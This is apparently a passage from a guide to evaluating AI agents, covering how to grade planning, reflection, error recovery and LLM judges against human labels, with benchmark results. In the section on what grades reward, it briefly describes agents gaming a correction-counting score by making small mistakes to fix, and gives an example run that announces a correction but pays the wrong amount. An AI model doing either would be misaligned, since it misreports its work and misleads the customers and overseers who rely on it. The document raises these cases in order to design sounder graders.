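A grader should check whether an agent's written reflection names something in the latest result that bears on the next action. "The check authorised $80, so pay $80" passes, because a different result would have required a different action. "I have carefully considered all the information and will proceed in the customer's best interest" is filler, because it fits any result and any next step. Both thoughts might come before the same payment, so a grader should not require reflection to always change the plan. Where an evaluator can rerun the agent, they can change the result, for instance from $80 to $68, and see whether the action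 changes with it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether reflection improves plans. Six open models each drafted a plan or a next step, and either the same model or an external critic reviewed the draft before the final version. In half of the trials, the reviewer received the six error types as criteria. The table shows the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

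| Reviewer | Criteria | Whole plans | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | None | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| The model itself | Six error types | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| External critic | None | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| External critic | Six error types | +30.8 | +4.7 |

Explicit criteria helped every model with whole plans, whichever reviewer was used. They made no consistent difference for next steps, where models that reviewed their own work usually did worse than without review. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent choosing a single step already has feedback from its tools, so further reflection can lead it to change things that were right. Graders should therefore not reward reflection for its length or frequency.

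The gains for whole plans may be inflated, because the judge looked for the same six error types that the reviewers were given. Sun and colleagues also had three models carry out their plans. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, revising the plans after criticism raised the average reward by 0.03 to 0.07, with GPT-4o's rising from 0.56 to 0.63. Better plans led to better results here, but the critic was Gemini 3 Pro, which plans far better than GPT-4o by the benchmark's own measure. The experiment also didn't test a critic without the criteria, so it can't confirm that the criteria themselves improve execution.

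### Efficiency and precautionary checks

Good planning also avoids needless work. TRACE measures this with an efficiency score based on the evidence bank, its list of tool calls and results:

Eff(τ) = |E_min| / |Eₙ|

Here |Eₙ| is the number of entries in the bank at the end of the run, and |E_min| is the number the judge considers necessary to derive the final answer. A score of 1 means the agent gathered nothing it didn't need. Kim and colleagues do not claim that such a run took the shortest possible path, which would be extremely hard to find.

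In the headphones refund, the agent makes five tool calls before its reply, and each adds an entry to the bank. The order and the policy already show that the customer is due $80, so a judge could decide that the eligibility check was unnecessary. The proper run would then score 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent broke the procedure by skipping the check, the bank would have four entries, all of them necessary, and the run would score higher, at 4/4, or 1.

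The wording of the judge's prompt might prevent this. Under the prompt, a result is inefficient only if it provides no useful context, no link between other results and no figure for the answer, and the eligibility tool does return a figure. But this definition is looser than the formula, so two judges could reasonably disagree.

The method penalizes other precautions more heavily. To test their judges, Kim and colleagues created inefficient runs, some by repeating a call with the same arguments to double-check the result. Repeating a calculation is wasteful, but repeating an eligibility check just before paying may not be if the customer took a day to reply and the order could have changed. Kim and colleagues also describe a run in which GPT-4.1 had already found a café's name but made another call to be cautious, which lowered its efficiency score.

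GPA's Execution Efficiency is better on this point. Its prompt allows a verification step that serves as a sanity check, provides new feedback or uses a different method. TRACE could simply count every check the procedure requires as necessary, whatever the result.

Efficiency is also a poor measure of runs that achieve nothing. Kim and colleagues normally score it only when the answer is right, but when they also calculated it for failed runs, Mistral-7B averaged 0.95 despite almost never answering correctly.

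Counting calls gives a cheap lookup the same weight as an expensive one. Sun and colleagues instead assigned a cost to each tool in 106 tasks and added tools that combined several steps at a lower cost. Gemini 3 Pro planned 91.2% of these tasks correctly at an average cost of 12.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned 82.5% correctly at 15.4. For a refund agent, an evaluator could extend this idea by comparing the cost of each check with the loss from a wrong payment.

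### Several valid paths

Some tools compare each run with a reference trace instead of judging the plan. Jia and colleagues mention Google's Vertex AI and LangChain's AgentEvals, which can check a run against an expected sequence of calls. The following table compares three other runs with the six calls of the headphones refund, which serve as the reference.

| Run | Calls in the same position | Calls present in any order | Sound? |
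|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy first, then continues as usual | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Skips the eligibility check | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Pays, then checks eligibility | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | No |

Matching by position gives the sound run the same score as the one that skipped the check, and a lower score than the one that paid too early. Ignoring order separates the sound run from the one that skipped the check, but gives full marks to the one that paid too early. A better test enforces order only where the procedure requires it. Studies of process grades and outcomes have tried another remedy, merging many runs into one reference.

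A reference plan is still useful as an example. Sun and colleagues give their judge an expert plan but tell it to treat the plan as one possible valid solution. An agent that departs from the plan has not made a logic error if its alternative is feasible and meets the constraints.

A grader that uses no reference may still penalise valid runs for the order of their calls. Kim and colleagues collected correct, efficient runs that differed only in call order, so every run should have scored 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, TRACE's efficiency score averaged 98.7. PIPA, an earlier method that grades whether each state of a run is consistent with the previous one, averaged 77.3, and its scores varied more between runs. The comparison favours TRACE somewhat, because PIPA was not designed to measure efficiency, but it shows why evaluators should test a grader on valid runs that order their calls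 differently before relying on it.

### A checklist for planning

For the initial plan, using only what the agent knew when it wrote it:

1. Does the plan pursue the user's goal and cover every part of the request?
2. Does it respect every explicit constraint, including required checks?
3. Does each step have what it needs from earlier steps?
4. Can the available tools do what the plan asks of them, and is there a better tool for any step?
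5. If the task is impossible or information is missing, does the agent say so or ask?

For the run that follows:

6. Did the agent carry out each step, or have a good reason to depart from the plan?
7. If it replanned, what triggered the change, and does the new plan address it?
8. Did any call serve no purpose, once required checks and sensible precautions are set aside?

### A checklist for reflection

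After each tool result:

1. Does the next thought or action reflect what the tool returned?
2. If the result contradicted something the agent believed, did the agent stop relying on it?
3. Did the agent notice any missing fact that its next action depends on?
4. Does the next action fit the result, whether that means changing the plan or keeping it?
5. If a tool failed, did the agent try a permitted alternative, or escalate if there was none?
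6. If the agent wrote a reflection, would a different result have made it inappropriate?

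## Recognising and correcting errors

When a tool reports a failure, the agent has an obvious reason to change its approach. Many errors produce no such report, for example when the agent opens the wrong record, misreads a figure, or receives a false value from a tool that seems to work.

### The stages of a correction

Suppose the customer who wants to return her headphones has two orders, and the agent opens the wrong one, for a $120 speaker. It reads the policy for speakers and tells her she will get $120 back. A full correction has six stages, and the agent can fail at any of them.

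| Stage | What a good agent does | A failure at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Sees that the order is for a speaker | Carries on with the refund |
| Acknowledge it | Writes that it has the wrong order | Switches orders without comment |
| Find the cause | Sees that it took the newest order without comparing the item | Blames the order system |
| Repair it | Looks up the headphones order | Looks up the newest order again |
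| Check the repair | Confirms that the new result is for headphones | Assumes that it is |
| Undo what followed | Reads the headphones policy and corrects the promise of $120 | Applies the speaker policy to the headphones |

Graders can easily overlook the last stage, because the run seems to have recovered once the agent has the right order. This stage is also hard for agents. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) tested more than ten models on 10,626 cases in which an agent calls several tools in parallel, and found that even the strongest struggled with errors that spread over several turns.

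A model that can tell a solution is wrong may still be unable to find the error or correct it. In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to mathematics problems and graded three tasks separately: judging whether the solution was correct (506 cases), finding the first wrong step and the type of error (347), and proposing what to do instead (280). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored below 65% on the first task, which is a yes-or-no question. Finding the error was harder. On the third task, models could often explain why a step needed changing but failed to suggest a usable replacement. GPT-4o labelled the position and type of each error, so some apparent mistakes on the second task may be mistakes in the labels.

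Jia and colleagues spread their questions about errors over several of the GPA judges. In paraphrase, they are:

- Tool Calling: did the agent acknowledge the errors its tools returned?
- Logical Consistency: before correcting an earlier error, did the agent say what was wrong?
- Plan Quality: does a new plan avoid repeating the steps that caused trouble in the old one?
- Execution Efficiency: did the agent fix simple mistakes, such as a wrong argument, without needing several attempts?

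An agent can change a failed call without fixing the error. If issue_refund rejects the amount "eighty dollars" because it accepts only numbers, "USD eighty" will fail for the same reason, while 80 fixes the error. A grader who checks only for identical repeated calls would accept both changes.

### Announced and silent errors

An announced error comes with a message that something went wrong, so the agent can notice it just by reading. Choosing a response is harder. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by the response they call for. The examples in this table apply that scheme to the refund.

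| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | lookup_order reports a dropped connection | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | get_policy says that the product name must not be empty | Call again with the name |
| Unrecoverable | check_eligibility denies access | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | lookup_order finds no such order | Depends on the context |

The first row needs an exception for payments. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout does not prove that the operation failed. If issue_refund times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a repeated call could pay the customer twice. The agent should check whether the refund exists before calling it again.

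A silent error produces no error message. The tool call seems to succeed but returns something false, or the agent misreads a correct result. Before faulting the agent, a grader has to establish that the agent could have noticed the error. If the order lookup returns a price of $104 for the $80 headphones, and the price appears nowhere else in the trace, the agent has no reason to doubt it. It would have reason to doubt a price of −$80 or a delivery date before the order date.

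### Errors in a model's own text

Early experiments asked language models to review their own answers without outside help. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), Huang and colleagues (2023) found that the quality of a model's feedback suffers without oracle labels, which are outside information about which answers are right. Agents at work seldom have these labels, which make the task much easier because a model that revises only the answers it knows to be wrong can't spoil a correct one.

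A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui placed the same error in two positions. In one condition the error stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other it stood in the user's message, and the model answered in a new turn. The gap between the two gives what Tsui calls the blind spot:

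B = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's own text) / P(correct | same error in the user's message)

Here P is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. If a model does so in 80% of cases when the error comes from the user and 28% when the error is its own, B is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 0.65. A value of 0 means the source of the error made no difference. B depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a model that scores 10% and 5% has the same blind spot as one that scores 80% and 40%.

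The test had three sets of errors: 286 trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 that GPT-4.1 planted in solutions to school mathematics problems; and 448 real errors from language models' solutions. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. For two closed models, it was 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge to correct many of the planted errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

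The results differ for mistakes that models make unprompted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, although this test cannot confirm that.

Agents built since then often run on reasoning models, to which the 64.5% figure does not apply, but the effect of position has been found again in agents. Woo and colleagues describe a later experiment on mathematics and logic tasks in which the same false claim appeared in an agent's thoughts, the user's message, a tool result or the system's memory. Moving the claim out of the thoughts raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. A developer could apply this by having a second model, or the same model in a fresh conversation,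 review a risky step.

### Recovery in tool-using agents

Most tests from 2026 place an error in a tool's result and track what the agent does next. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built from 400 tasks. Each task runs once without a fault and four times with one. The fault is either announced or silent, and either temporary or permanent. Temporary faults affect only the first call, so a retry works. Permanent faults require the agent to find another route or, if there is none, to stop in an orderly way.

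Their recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent made one of these valid responses. An agent can therefore recover from the fault and still fail the task for another reason. The table gives the average rate for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the prompt warned them about faulty tools. The figures for silent faults are calculated from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

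| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

The prompt used to generate the silent faults specified errors that common sense could detect, such as negative prices or weather for the wrong city. Even so, without the warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 5.75% of tasks with a silent temporary fault, compared with 77% of tasks without a fault. With the warning, its completion rate on the faulty tasks rose to 27.75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 6.75% to 43.25%.

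Part of this weakness may come from the benchmark's software. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but stored them all in the model's history. The model then treated the other calls as if they had run.

A low recovery rate also doesn't show which stage failed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) graded noticing, replanning and recovery separately. The study ran 1,920 trials, most with one fault, on 24 multi-turn tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and share trading. Three of the four kinds of fault were announced: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a false value in the correct format. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, and similar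 pairs from DeepSeek and Qwen.

The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an announced fault and 58.8% of those with a silent one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how well they told false results from true ones. However, the software made results false by changing numbers by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list, and some of these changes may have been impossible to notice because the agent had nothing to compare the result with.

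Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a run by the same model without the fault. The baseline is 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs agreed. Recovery was close to this baseline after a silent fault (60.4%) but fell to 39.9% after the loss of a tool. Agents often missed false values, but these did little damage to the final state, because an agent that only reads a false value may change nothing in the database. It may still pass the false value on to the user.

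The paired models also show that noticing an error and changing course are separate behaviours. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule about reasoning models, and one DeepSeek model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so those calls never ran.

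Asking agents to be careful has had mixed results. In Kraishan's study, two Claude models received an added instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected, but it did not change how often they noticed faults. The ToolMaze warning was far more specific, telling agents to look for missing fields, implausible values and wrong types, and to stop if no tool could do the job. The faults in ToolMaze were also more blatant, so the two findings are compatible.

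Telling the agent that a result is faulty tests the later stages more directly. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes such a test on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, using four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A program attached a notice to the tool's result, identifying the fault and the tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Most runs still failed, so noticing the fault was one of several obstacles.

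Agents' own errors are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they will occur. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines errors that annotators found in ordinary runs. Agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%) in web tasks. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, the median recovery took two steps. A grader who stops at the first wrong step would therefore fail many runs in which the agent soon corrects its error.

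Some findings about weak recovery already look dated. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents carry out specified tasks in a private copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects, and a program checks the resulting files and whether the agents did the required reads and verification. Revised recovery instructions helped GPT-4o mini, but the newer models Sol and Claude already completed the recoverable cases. The prompt supplied the text that the agents had to write, so the benchmark tested only execution, but the result still suggests that simple, recoverable faults no longer separate strong agents from one another. The difficulty with silent faults has lasted longer, appearing in both the 2025 models that Kraishan tested and the newer ones that Zhu and colleagues tested.

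### Measuring correction

Three rates describe how well an agent corrects errors:

- Notice rate = errors the agent noticed / all errors it met
- Repair rate = errors it repaired / all errors it met
- False correction rate = correct steps it wrongly changed / all correct steps

The third rate matters because an agent can raise the first by flagging every step. Suppose two agents review the same 100 steps, of which 10 are wrong. The sceptical agent flags and redoes all 100, while the selective agent flags only those that conflict with an observation.

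| | Sceptical agent | Selective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed | 10 of 10 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Errors repaired | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Correct steps spoiled | 18 of 90 (20%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |
| Correct steps after review | 78 | 93 |

The sceptical agent wins on the first two rates and leaves the work worse than it found it, with 78 correct steps instead of 90. If e is the share of steps that are wrong, r the repair rate and f the false correction rate, then review changes the share of correct steps by:

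gain = e × r − (1 − e) × f

For the sceptical agent this is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.2, or −0.12. With the same repair rate, its false correction rate would have to be below 6.7% for its corrections to help overall. The more accurate an agent is initially, the lower this limit is, because the agent has fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to spoil. This may partly explain why models in the tests by Sun and colleagues usually did worse when they reviewed their own next steps.

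Evaluators should measure noticing on correct results as well as faulty ones, as Kraishan did, and they need to decide what counts as noticing. Kraishan's judge read the agent's next words without being told whether the result was faulty, so an agent that saw the problem and silently worked around it counted as having missed it. Kraishan also labelled a sample of 92 trials by hand, and the judge's labels matched in 85.9% of them on whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agreement was much weaker on a finer scheme that also recorded whether the agent had noticed the problem and explained it away.

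Recognising an error and repairing it need separate evidence, because an agent can reach the right state without noticing anything. In Kraishan's data, agents recovered in 55.6% of cases where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of cases where they did not. These figures combine different types of fault, some easy to miss and others hard to repair. Within the same type of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed it, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

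The share of tool calls an agent wastes after a fault is also worth recording. For each run with a fault, Zhu and colleagues divide the smallest number of calls that could finish the task after the fault by the number the agent made, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that needed four calls and made eight scores 0.5. A failed run scores 1, so the average combines wasted calls with failures and can be interpreted only alongside the recovery rate.

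### What the grade rewards

A grade for correcting errors can favour agents that make them. Suppose an eligibility service authorises $68 for a pair of headphones, and a grader gives one point for each correction visible in the trace. An agent that enters the wrong amount and then corrects it would earn a point that an agent entering $68 the first time would not.

| Run | Visible corrections | Points |
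|---|---|---|
| Pays $68 straight away | None | 0 |
| Plans to pay $80, notices the error and pays $68 | One | 1 |
| Writes "Correction: the amount is $68" and pays $80 | One | 1 |

Scoring runs by the number of errors repaired can rank a flawless run last and put the worst run in a tie for first. Using the repair rate, the share of errors that the agent corrects, doesn't solve this because a run without errors has a rate of 0/0. An evaluator who enters that as zero will penalise the flawless agent again. The average repair rate should exclude runs without errors and be reported alongside the number of errors.

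A safer way to grade is to deduct points for an error and restore some of them if the agent's actions show a repair. If an error loses 3 points and a repair restores 2, a run with no error scores 0, a run with a repaired error scores −1, and a run with an unrepaired error scores −3. An announcement without a repair restores nothing. This also avoids a problem in training, where an agent that gained points for corrections could learn to make small mistakes and fix them.

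The GPA prompts avoid part of the problem. Logical Consistency requires an acknowledgement only if there was an error to correct, so a flawless run loses no marks, and Execution Efficiency lowers the score for repeated attempts caused by preventable mistakes. But an agent can still lose marks for correcting an error without acknowledging it.

An agent deserves credit for acknowledging an error when someone else has relied on it. The customer who expects $120 for a speaker needs to hear that the figure was wrong, and a colleague who takes over the case needs to know what the agent has already done. A remark in the agent's private thoughts helps neither of them. It may help the agent, as the effect of "Wait" suggests, but then the benefit should appear in the next action, where a grader can credit it.

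### A checklist for error handling

For each error, using only what the agent could have known at the time:

1. Did a tool announce the error, or did something in the trace contradict the false value? If neither, don't fault the agent for missing it.
2. Did the agent notice, in its words or its actions, and how many steps later?
3. Did its response fit the cause, or did it repeat the call that failed or change something irrelevant?
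4. If the failed call could have moved money or changed data, did the agent find out whether it had taken effect before trying again?
5. Did a later observation confirm the repair?
6. Did the agent redo the steps that depended on the error, and reverse or report any effects outside the conversation?
7. Did it tell anyone who had received false information?

For the run as a whole:

8. Did the agent change any correct step, or report a problem where there was none?
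9. Would a run without the error have scored at least as well as this one?

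## Studies that compare automated graders with human labels

Evaluators need to know how often a judge is wrong before they rely on it to grade reasoning. They usually test this by having people label a set of traces, running the judge on the same traces and counting the disagreements.

### How the comparison works

Annotators may mark each error and the step where it occurred, label every step, or score the run as a whole. Ideally, two people label the same material independently, because their level of agreement limits how closely an automated grader can match them both. When two experts disagree about whether a step made progress, for example, the grader can agree with only one of them.

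Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two people label 100 steps of refund runs, each marks 10 as wrong, and 7 of those are the same steps. They agree on 94 steps (7 wrong and 87 right), which sounds excellent, but two people who each picked 10 steps at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of steps on which the two people agree, and C is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, so they achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

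The same problem affects a judge's accuracy. If 10 of the 100 steps are wrong, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate but finds none of the errors. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real errors that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, here "wrong" and "right", so the rare answer counts as much as the common one.

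| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "wrong" | F1 for "right" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 8 steps, 6 of them wrong | 94% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Approves everything | 90% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

AgentProcessBench showed its annotators model-generated labels, which may have influenced their own because people tend to accept plausible suggestions. If so, a judge built on a similar model could agree with the human labels more often than its accuracy justifies.

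Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, by contrast, banned annotators from using language models. Their team at NVIDIA collected 67,264 labels on 305 desktop computer tasks, such as building a spreadsheet and copying its chart into a presentation. A reviewer labelled each run without seeing the annotator's work and sent it back if their labels differed on more than 5% of steps. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, which explains why evaluators want automated judges.

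The labelling rule can also change how much one mistake lowers a judge's score. In AgentProcessBench, an error also counts against the later steps that depend on it. If an agent opens the wrong order at step 2 and uses it until step 6, a judge that overlooks the error gets five labels wrong. Under a scheme that records each error once, at the step where it began, the same judge misses one error. Scores from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even if both are meant to measure how well a judge finds errors.

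### Finding errors in long traces

TRAIL, a dataset from 2025, records each error once. Experts marked 809 errors in 148 agent traces, or about 5.5 per trace. Of these traces, 117 came from a research agent answering questions from the GAIA benchmark and 31 from a coding agent working on software problems from SWE-bench. According to Jia and colleagues, the best model at the time achieved only about 11% accuracy on TRAIL's task, in which one judge had to find, locate and classify the errors in a trace. The task was hard partly because many traces were too long for the models to read in full. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and later work has removed much of the repeated text from the traces.

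Jia and colleagues used TRAIL to test GPA, their set of separate judges for planning, tool use, consistency and efficiency. They compared six of these judges with TRAIL's general judge on 59 research traces containing 281 annotated errors. Three people checked whether the judges' output identified each annotated error and cited the right place in the trace.

| | Errors identified | Errors located |
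|---|---|---|
| General judge | 151 (54%) | 87 (31%) |
| General judge, told how the agent is built | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |
| Six GPA judges together | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) |

The difference was widest for errors that annotators had rated as low-impact. The GPA judges identified 81% of these, while the general judge identified between 23% and 30%. The GPA judges must also have identified all 129 high-impact errors, given the totals.

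Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to dividing the work among specialised judges. The experiment only partly supports this, because the GPA judges also had six chances to find each error and had seen one or two worked examples from similar traces. Their published figures imply that no single GPA judge found more than 156 of the 281 errors, about the same as the general judge. The gain came from pooling judges that found different errors. Running the general judge six times with the same examples would show how much of the gain depends on specialisation.

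### Whether the judges raised false alarms

A judge could identify 95% of errors by criticising almost everything, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of errors found. Jia and colleagues report precision for each judge. On the test traces, it ranges from 0.37 for Plan Quality to 0.88 for Tool Calling, and is 0.76 for Logical Consistency.

These figures appear to measure something else, however. Annotators had assigned 128 of the 281 errors to Tool Calling. The Tool Calling judge's recall of 0.969 means that it caught 124 of them, and its precision of 0.879 means that it had 17 false positives. Its published accuracy is 0.925, which is the correct result if the total is 281:

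(124 caught + 136 correctly left to other judges) / 281 = 0.925

The same calculation reproduces the accuracy of the other five judges to within rounding. The 17 false positives are therefore real errors that the annotators assigned to a different measure. The calculation excludes any objection a judge makes to a sound step by the agent.

Jia and colleagues describe the figures differently. They write that their judges sometimes found genuine errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed, and that counting these as false positives made precision look worse than it was. Missed errors are a problem for any test against human labels, because a judge's correct flag can be scored as wrong. But the arithmetic suggests that flags outside the 281 annotated errors didn't count for or against the judges. The results are good evidence that the judges miss few annotated errors, but they don't show how often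 the judges would report errors in a run that has none.

Comparing the judges' scores for whole runs with human scores partly checks whether the judges find imaginary faults, because a judge that does will score runs too low. One person scored each run from 0 to 3 on each measure, and another verified the scores. With the two middle scores merged, the Logical Consistency judge matched the human score in 88% of the test runs, but the Execution Efficiency judge matched it in only 36%. Jia and colleagues suspect that the Execution Efficiency judge lowered scores for errors unrelated to efficiency.

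The judge that agreed least with people was also the most stable of the six, so an evaluator who tested only for repeatability would have chosen it. When it graded the same research traces five times, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between repeated gradings, was 0.93.

Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at Snowflake, both designed and tested GPA's judges. Snowflake sells a data agent and used GPA to improve it. The errors came from TRAIL's annotators, which guards against choosing errors that suit the judges, but the team still had to decide which of the judges' comments matched which errors. This matching can change the result considerably. According to human reviewers, the Tool Calling judge found 96.9% of the errors assigned to it, but according to an automated reviewer used in later experiments, the same prompts found 78.6%.

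Evaluators who use GPA with a different agent will probably also need to adapt the prompts. The Logical Consistency judge found 57.9% of the logical consistency errors in the research traces when its prompt gave only the generic definitions, and 83.6% once the prompt described the agent and gave examples. The automated reviewer produced both figures.

### Four questions about each step

OSWorld-Pro tests more precisely what a judge can and can't see in a trace. Wang and colleagues divided each task into subgoals that the agent has to complete in order, about nine per task. For each step, annotators answered four questions:

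| Question | Agreement between people (kappa) | Second person (macro-F1) | GPT-5.6 Sol (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible in this environment? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did this step make progress towards it? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did this step complete it? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The second person is the reviewer who labelled the run without seeing the annotator's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort, had the best average score among the judges tested. All of them came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, because Wang and colleagues wanted the judge to read an entire run at once, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and requests that large caused errors with the other models they tried.

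The judge does nearly as well as people at identifying which subgoal the agent is pursuing and whether the agent has completed it. Judging all 305 runs cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. The judge is a good substitute for hours of human work when a developer wants to know how far an agent got before it failed.

The judge is much worse at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible. Annotators marked 15.3% of the subgoals that agents were working on as infeasible, for example because a file was missing or the program lacked a menu option. The judge marked only 5.1% as infeasible. Even if all of those judgments had been correct, it would have found only a third of the infeasible subgoals, and its macro-F1 could not have been much higher than 72.

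More reasoning made this problem worse. With reasoning switched off, the same model answered no for 9.7% of subgoals and scored 67.5 on feasibility. At maximum effort, its feasibility score fell to 61.9, while its completion score rose from 67.8 to 94.3. A setting that improves one kind of verdict may not improve the others.

Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a change that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug may or may not count as progress. This explains why people agree less on these questions, but they still agree with each other far more than the judge agrees with them.

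Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The annotators' guide has a page of rules that define progress as an observable change, generally don't count steps that only verify earlier work, and list the conditions that make a subgoal infeasible. The judge has to decide whether each subgoal is "feasible, being progressed towards, and completed" without these definitions, so it could reasonably count a careful check as progress when the annotators had been told not to. An easy test would be to give the judge the annotators' rules and see how much the gap shrinks.

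### What the gap means for grading adaptation

To judge whether an agent adapted well, a grader must assess whether the agent's current subgoal is still possible and whether the agent is making progress. The agent should change its plan or escalate if the subgoal has become impossible, and should usually continue if it is still making progress. A grader that can recognise only completed subgoals can assess whether the agent succeeded, but not whether it was right to persist.

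GPT-5.6 Sol calls far more subgoals feasible than people do, so it mistakes infeasible subgoals for feasible ones more often than the reverse. This kind of error could lead a judge to favor the wrong agent. Suppose a shop's procedure forbids a refund without an eligibility check, and the eligibility service is down for the day. One agent retries the service twice and then passes the case to a colleague, while another retries it thirty times. A judge that labels the check as still feasible might fault the first agent for giving up and credit the second with persistence.

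When agents in OSWorld-Pro attempted an infeasible subgoal, Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on it and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. This difference would help in choosing an agent, because success rates don't measure wasted effort, but the reliability of the comparison depends on how accurately the infeasible subgoals were labeled.

The benchmark's analysis of which actions fail needs similar caution. Wang and colleagues used the judge to grade new runs by 14 models and calculated how often each type of action made progress. They justify relying on the judge because it correctly predicts the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, close to a human reviewer's 95.6%. That accuracy supports the completion rates, but the action analysis depends on verdicts about progress, where the judge scored 74.7. Large differences between models, such as 92.5% of clicks making progress for Claude Opus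 4.8 and 39.0% for MiniMax M3, probably reflect the agents, while a difference of a few points could come from the judge.

For a refund agent, the evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by checking separately whether the task was feasible. The service's logs show when it was down, and the refund procedure lists who may approve an exception. A judge given these facts doesn't have to infer them from the agent's failed attempts.

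### Judges that can inspect the environment

Judges make some errors because they miss evidence. According to Jia and colleagues' summary, AgentRewardBench, another 2025 comparison of judges with human labels, found that fixed rules underestimated how often agents succeeded because they rejected valid runs that took an unexpected route. It also found that language model judges often overestimated success and missed important details in long, complex traces.

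A judge that only reads a trace has to rely on what the agent and its tools wrote down. If an agent says it changed every heading in a document, the judge may have no way to confirm this. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could check the agent's work. They replayed agents' actions on files, databases and office documents so that the judge could inspect the result with tools. For search tasks, the judge could look things up on the web. The test had 155 tasks and 516 runs.

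The same two models acted as judges with and without tools. The figures are F1 scores, averaged over seven groups of tasks.

| Judge | Trace only | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

The gain was largest for presentations, at 31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and smallest for databases, at 2 and 6 points, possibly because a database command shows what it changes, while a trace of clicks reveals little about how a slide looks. Allowing the judge more turns with its tools also improved its scores. More reasoning did not always help, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort.

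Shi and colleagues say that their judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them, but their results support this for DeepSeek-V3.2 and not for GPT-5 mini, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the trace alone. A stronger model can partly make up for missing tools. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because F1 here measures only how well a judge identifies successes. A judge that calls every run a success would have an F1 of 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

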